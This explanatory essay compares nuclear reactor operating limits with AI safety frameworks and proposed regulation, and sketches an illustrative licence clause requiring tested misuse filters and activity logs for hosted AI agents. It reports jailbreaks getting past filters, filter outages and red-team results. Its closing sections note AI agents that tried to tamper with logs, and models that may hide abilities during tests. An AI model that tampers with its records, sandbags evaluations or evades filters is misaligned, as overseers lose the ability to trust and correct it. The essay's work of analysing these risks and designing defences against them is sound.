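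Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first to September 2023 and records that sixteen companies committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

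The US proposals are not law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a third plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

| | California driving permits | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Frontier safety frameworks | US proposals of late 2026 |
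|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable limit | Yes for places and conditions, but no maximum crash rate | Provider tests against metrics and thresholds it sets in advance | Mostly qualitative descriptions of capability | Largely left to a future regulator |
| Minimum working safeguards | Communication link and ability to reach a minimal risk condition | Human oversight, logging and cybersecurity, among others | Safeguards tied to capability levels, chosen by the company | Largely left to a future regulator |
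| Scheduled tests | Testing before deployment, then reporting | Testing before sale, then monitoring under the provider's plan | Evaluations at times the company chooses | Government or outside evaluations |
| Action with a deadline | Two minutes to direct cars away from an emergency area | "Immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall; up to 15 working days if an authority orders correction | Some require a halt; repair times are rare | Power to block models or training; Amodei adds a waiting period |
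| Outside approval of changes | Yes, for a changed ODD | Usually self-assessment; an outside body for some biometric systems | No | Approval before release under MONITOR |

The AI Act comes fairly close to the nuclear pattern in what it requires after a problem. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, and must tell the provider and the authorities. But this trigger depends on someone's judgement about risk, which is easier to dispute than a diesel generator's failure to start in its monthly test. The Act also does not specify how long a company may keep running a system with one safeguard out of order, whereas LCOs routinely set such limits.

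Under Amodei's plan, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is a minimum wait, so it is closer to the hold on a reactor restart than to a repair time, which is a maximum. The SAFE AI Act, like Amodei's plan, would place government evaluators inside companies. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

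The company frameworks are weakest on measurable limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored only 52%. These scores assess the written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

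Khlaaf and Myers West make a more basic criticism. If a company claims that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but gives no definition or probability, nobody can verify the claim. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for measurable risk thresholds, with safety margins that allow for uncertainty and the possible failure of safeguards. The institute classed the boundary in Anthropic's 2025 framework as qualitative.

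Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, set one of the more specific thresholds. Its highest level for AI self-improvement applied if AI produced a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks instead of about twenty, and sustained that pace for several months. The level also applied if an AI agent had superhuman ability as a research scientist. In either case, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

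OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement has a number and a required action, so it looks more like an operating limit than most of its counterparts. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay that quotes the threshold, objects that its indicators can't be measured and would register too late. For example, if "several months" means three, developers would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition was met. The wording also lets OpenAI resume once it has *specified* the safeguards, whereas a reactor operator has to get the equipment working first. The essay proposes halting when models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation.

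A company can also rewrite its own limit. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web recounted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Under California's law, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. A nuclear operator would need a licence amendment to change its operating limits.

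### Fallbacks and safeguards in current models

Some deployed models already have a fallback that resembles the reduced state in Lee and colleagues' safety cases. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Users could still get answers to those requests, but without the stronger model's abilities. This fallback depends on the safeguards detecting which requests to divert. If they stop working, the stronger model may answer those requests, so a limit modelled on nuclear operating limits would set how long Anthropic could keep the model available without working safeguards.

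Whether a safeguard works may also depend on how people access the model. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of all answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build the model into their own software.

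The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface, so inactive safeguards may not explain the errors. Anthropic's reply still raises a problem of operability. Like a pump cut off from its cooling water, an election safeguard may be in working order but fail to protect someone who asks a question through an app that bypasses it.

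## Could a similar rule be written for an advanced AI system?

A regulator could write such a rule today for a hosted AI service (one that runs on the company's own servers), but would have to choose several of the rule's numbers without an agreed basis. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Companies in those industries usually test for predefined conditions and often respond with a specific action. Özcan found that in AI both the condition and the response are "loosely defined".

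### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration that no regulator or company has proposed. It applies to a hosted AI agent that can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. The misuse filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The activity log records the agent's actions and the filter's decisions.

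> **Illustrative licence clause**
>
> *Limiting condition.* Whenever anyone can use the service, the misuse filter and the activity log must be operable on all traffic, including traffic from staff, contractors and other companies' software.
>
> *Tests.* Every hour, the operator must send a test request through each route into the service and confirm that the filter blocks it and the log records it. Every week, an independent tester must run 1,000 attacks that the operator has not seen. The filter must detect at least 95% of them.
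>
> *Required actions.* If either safeguard fails, the operator must take the actions in the table. Each time limit starts when the engineer on duty determines that the condition exists.

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| The filter or the log fails on any traffic | Restrict that traffic by sending it to a weaker model and removing the agent's tools | 1 hour |
| | Repair the safeguard and repeat the test successfully | 24 hours |
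| The operator misses either deadline, or both safeguards fail together | Suspend the affected traffic | 1 hour |

### A filter outage

Suppose that at 10:00 on a Tuesday a software update stops the filter from checking requests that arrive through other companies' apps. The 10:30 test request gets through, and at 10:40 the engineer on duty confirms the failure. The operator has until 11:40 to move that traffic to a weaker model without tools, and until 10:40 on Wednesday to repair the filter. If the repair fails, the operator must suspend the traffic by 11:40 on Wednesday. People who use the service directly are unaffected.

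The full model may run unfiltered for 100 minutes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent Anthropic filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges when tested on real traffic. If the affected apps produced 600,000 exchanges an hour, a million would go unfiltered in that time, and a similar filter would have flagged about 500 of them. Some of those would have been harmless, because filters also flag innocent requests.

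A real outage at Anthropic lasted much longer. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged traffic.

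Under the illustrative clause, Anthropic would have had to suspend that traffic within an hour of confirming the failure. An hourly test on those platforms would have revealed the failure on the first day. But Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had not considered the platforms as a source of risk, so the company's staff might have left them off the list of routes to test. As with the leak at Davis-Besse, the deadline would not have started until somebody discovered the problem. A regulator would therefore also need evidence that the list of routes is complete.

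Anthropic later used a model to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate attack exercises, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They could do this because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. For its newest models, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If it had kept the contractors' transcripts for only that long, investigators could have examined about one month of the eleven. The clause would also need to set a retention period, though a longer period would mean storing more of customers' private data.

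### Numbers without an agreed basis

The one-hour deadline for restricting traffic has a rough precedent. In a separate incident on the same platforms, contractors used models they were not supposed to access, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The 24-hour repair deadline is harder to justify. Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers set their timelines for updating safeguards unilaterally. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a developer one month to respond to rising risk, but calls that figure "an arbitrary stand-in".

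Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could derive numerical limits from an agreed level of risk. Testers try to get dangerous answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. Experts estimate how long an inexperienced attacker would persist and how much the model's help would improve the attacker's chances. The developer combines these results to estimate the expected harm that the model adds, which must stay below a threshold. The developer must also show that this harm would stay below the threshold for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

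The time allowed for repairs could follow the same reasoning as the risk-based completion times for reactors. If losing the filter adds *h* units of expected harm an hour, and the licence allows *b* units for each outage, the operator has *b* ÷ *h* hours to restore it. No regulator has set *b*, and *h* depends heavily on experts' guesses about attackers.

The minimum detection rate is probably the weakest number in the clause. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A 95% detection rate therefore gives little protection unless the operator also limits retries, for example by banning accounts. Because of sampling error, a filter that truly detects 95% of attacks would also score anywhere from about 93.6% to 96.4% in 19 out of 20 tests of this size, so the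 pass mark would have to be higher than the rate the regulator wants.

Cunningham and colleagues instead measure how hard it is for people to break the filter. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against an older filter, and 2 in 226,000 against a newer design. The only attack on the newer design that worked for every target question took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the older one. A licence could set a minimum time for finding such an attack instead of a detection rate, but the result would depend on who did the testing. For a later version, testers in the company's bounty programme found no attack that worked on everything, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

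The clause would also have to specify when a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, makes the filter inoperable. If every jailbreak counted, no filter would stay operable for long. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. The clause could treat a jailbreak at level 3 or 4 as a failure of the filter, but Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and says no agreed framework exists.

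### Indirect measurements

AI developers have no measurement comparable to a reactor's coolant temperature for what a model can do, still less for what it is trying to do. They rely mostly on test scores, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats as proxies for a hazard. Estimating the risk also requires knowing who might attack, what they would target and how the harm would come about. Tests can stop registering gains in capability, which The Next Web reports has happened with Anthropic's clearest evaluations because its models already score so highly. Models may also hide abilities during a test.

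A rule about safeguards avoids much of this difficulty. An engineer can see whether the filter blocked a test request without knowing what the model would have done with it. The hourly test therefore fits the IAEA's advice that staff should be able to measure a limit directly and tell whether it has been breached. The weekly test fits that advice less well because its result depends on which attacks the tester chose.

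Someone must still judge which models are capable enough to need a filter, and a developer that makes this judgement alone can change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 report, the company says that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A regulator would therefore want to approve both the clause and the definition of which models it covers.

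### No accepted accident analysis

Reactor limits start from a fixed list of design basis accidents. Touzet and colleagues consider such a list unworkable for advanced AI because general-purpose models have too many possible behaviours, they can acquire abilities nobody predicted, and developers can't directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds similar gaps in the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier models. It is unclear which hazards a developer should identify, for example whether a model's having learned the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Frontier AI also lacks the established standards from which engineers in other industries can derive safety requirements.

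Their other criticism also applies to the illustrative clause. They object to judging safety mainly at deployment, because aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because they don't crash in tests. By that standard, a working filter on a finished model is a small part of the argument for safety.

Even without a complete analysis of an AI system, a regulator can begin with conservative limits and revise them with experience, as the IAEA's draft DS532 would require for new kinds of reactor. Nuclear regulators also set limits before they had a complete analysis. The US rule on technical specifications dates from 1968, seven years before the first study to apply probabilistic methods systematically to reactor accidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict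 with the traditional analysis.

Some regulators of dangerous technology make almost no use of probabilities. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. Touzet and colleagues report that the programme excludes probabilistic estimates from certification because nobody can verify them, and instead requires evidence from observations, measurements and tests. An AI regulator could ask for the same kinds of evidence to show that a filter is working, even before anyone agrees on how likely a catastrophe is.

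AI developers already use conservative margins, but they choose these margins themselves. Anthropic set the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, and reported at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company argues that this margin limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, which may get a borderline request through without reaching the model's most dangerous abilities. A wider margin helps less when an attacker makes a dangerous request look entirely innocent.

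Experience may not help much with the rarest and worst outcomes, because there will be few cases to learn from. Touzet and colleagues want proof that the most severe of these cannot happen, which nobody can currently give for a large AI model. The reply is therefore much stronger for everyday misuse than for catastrophe.

### No clear operating domain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that the usual methods of high-reliability engineering depend on knowing exactly what a device should do and in what environment. A spacecraft sensor, for example, must report a certain quantity at a certain rate and within a stated error. Engineers can predict its performance from its components and compare the prediction with tests. Nobody could write a similar specification for an AI that founds and runs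 an innovative company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

Byrnes thinks these methods are the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but that nobody yet knows how to apply them to such an AI. He also thinks a longer list of prohibitions would not solve the problem, because a capable system that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes.

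The regulator can avoid part of this problem by licensing particular uses, tools and permissions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the related recommendation that regulation target uses and their effects. It argues that rules for a whole general-purpose model can refer to little except technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power it uses, which are often poor proxies for harm. A children's story and a legal document raise different concerns even if the same model writes both.

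A licence might allow an AI agent to read and draft emails but not send them, or to edit code in one project but not install it on a live system. Software can enforce these limits by withholding the relevant tool. Limits on subject matter are harder to enforce. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, but says that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ mainly in who is asking and with what authority. It blocks both kinds on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict them to trusted users.

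A reader of Byrnes's post made a similar argument, suggesting that engineers aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared that to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track, which may fail at high speed in cold rain. His answer seems right for an agent that people want to run a company unsupervised for years. It is a weaker objection to a licence that limits the agent to the conditions it was tested in, although companies would have to give up some of what makes a general agent valuable.

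### When shutdown is not a safe state

Suspending an AI service can itself cause harm. It may interrupt an agent that has moved only half the records from one database to another, or cut off a security team that is relying on the service during an attack. A reactor also needs care after shutdown, but its operators have planned and practised for that state.

One example is the US government's restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. On 12 June 2026, three days after the models' release, the government restricted foreign nationals' access because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5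 after the government gave approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's testing found that several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. If that finding is right, the suspension took a useful service away from defenders, while attackers could still get the same information from other models.

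Graded restrictions are usually a better response. Under the illustrative clause, the operator first removes tools and switches to a weaker model, and it suspends only the affected traffic. Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 already switches models for individual requests. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government assess the severity of each new jailbreak and respond in proportion. But an operator can restrict only the groups it can tell apart, as the June suspension showed. The operator should therefore test in advance whether it can separate users and switch models. Agents should also have a safe way to finish or undo a task when they lose their tools.

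None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer can't switch off those copies or make their users keep a filter running, so a binding limit would have to apply before the weights are released. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers only models that users reach through the developer's servers, as does the illustrative clause.

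### Agents that interfere with their controls

Unlike a diesel generator, an AI agent might alter the records of its monthly test in order to pass. METR and Redwood Research found that AI agents had tried to tamper with logs during an incident in July 2026 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An operator that relied on an agent's own records might therefore believe that it was meeting the clause when it was not.

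The obvious defence is to give the agent no password or permission that would let it change the filter, the log or the test schedule. The log should run on a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The independent tester should compare the log with other evidence, such as records from the websites and databases the agent used. Companies already use similar precautions against dishonest employees, but a capable agent may still find and exploit flaws in the separate systems.

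Making a filter truly independent of the model also costs money. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computing cost of their filter more than 40-fold compared with an earlier design, partly by using signals from inside the model it protects. They combine these signals with a separate classifier and find that the two complement each other. Still, a change in the model could also change these signals, so the model and part of its filter might fail together. The calculation for nuclear plants, in which an independent limiter makes dangerous settings rare, does not hold if the two failures are linked.

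The people who check the controls need independence too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of leading companies sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority. Clear authority matters for the illustrative clause because an engineer has to declare the filter inoperable and start the clock, possibly against the wishes of colleagues who want to keep the service running.

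### Fast updates and slow approvals

In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer updates its models and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. If each new filter needed a licence amendment, with a comment period of about a month like the NRC's, about 30 more versions would be waiting by the time the first period closed. Attackers could keep using a known jailbreak in the meantime.

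The licence should therefore fix what the filter must achieve and leave its design to the operator. The tests for diesel generators likewise check performance. The operator of an AI service could install any new filter that passed the required tests, but would need approval to lower the detection rate, lengthen a deadline or exempt some traffic.

Tests of an AI system's filters are important, and they have to change quickly. Developers train filters on known jailbreaks, so a filter can score well on an old set of attacks and still miss new ones. But if the tester replaces the attacks every week, the score may fall even though nobody has changed the filter. The regulator could approve the method for choosing attacks and let the tester apply it without further permission.

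A new model is a harder case than a new filter. The filter may detect the same share of attacks as before, but each one it misses could do more damage if the model is more capable. A 95% limit that was acceptable for the old model might then be too low. Before release, the operator should have to show that the existing limits are still adequate, and wait for approval if they are not. This would slow the release of the most capable models, which is a drawback, especially if competitors abroad do not face the same delay.

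A rule for emergency changes could let the operator tighten a restriction immediately but require approval to loosen it. Tightening can also do harm; for example, the filter that Anthropic added in June also blocks more ordinary coding requests. But the rule would let the operator respond quickly to a new attack, and the regulator could review the restriction afterwards.
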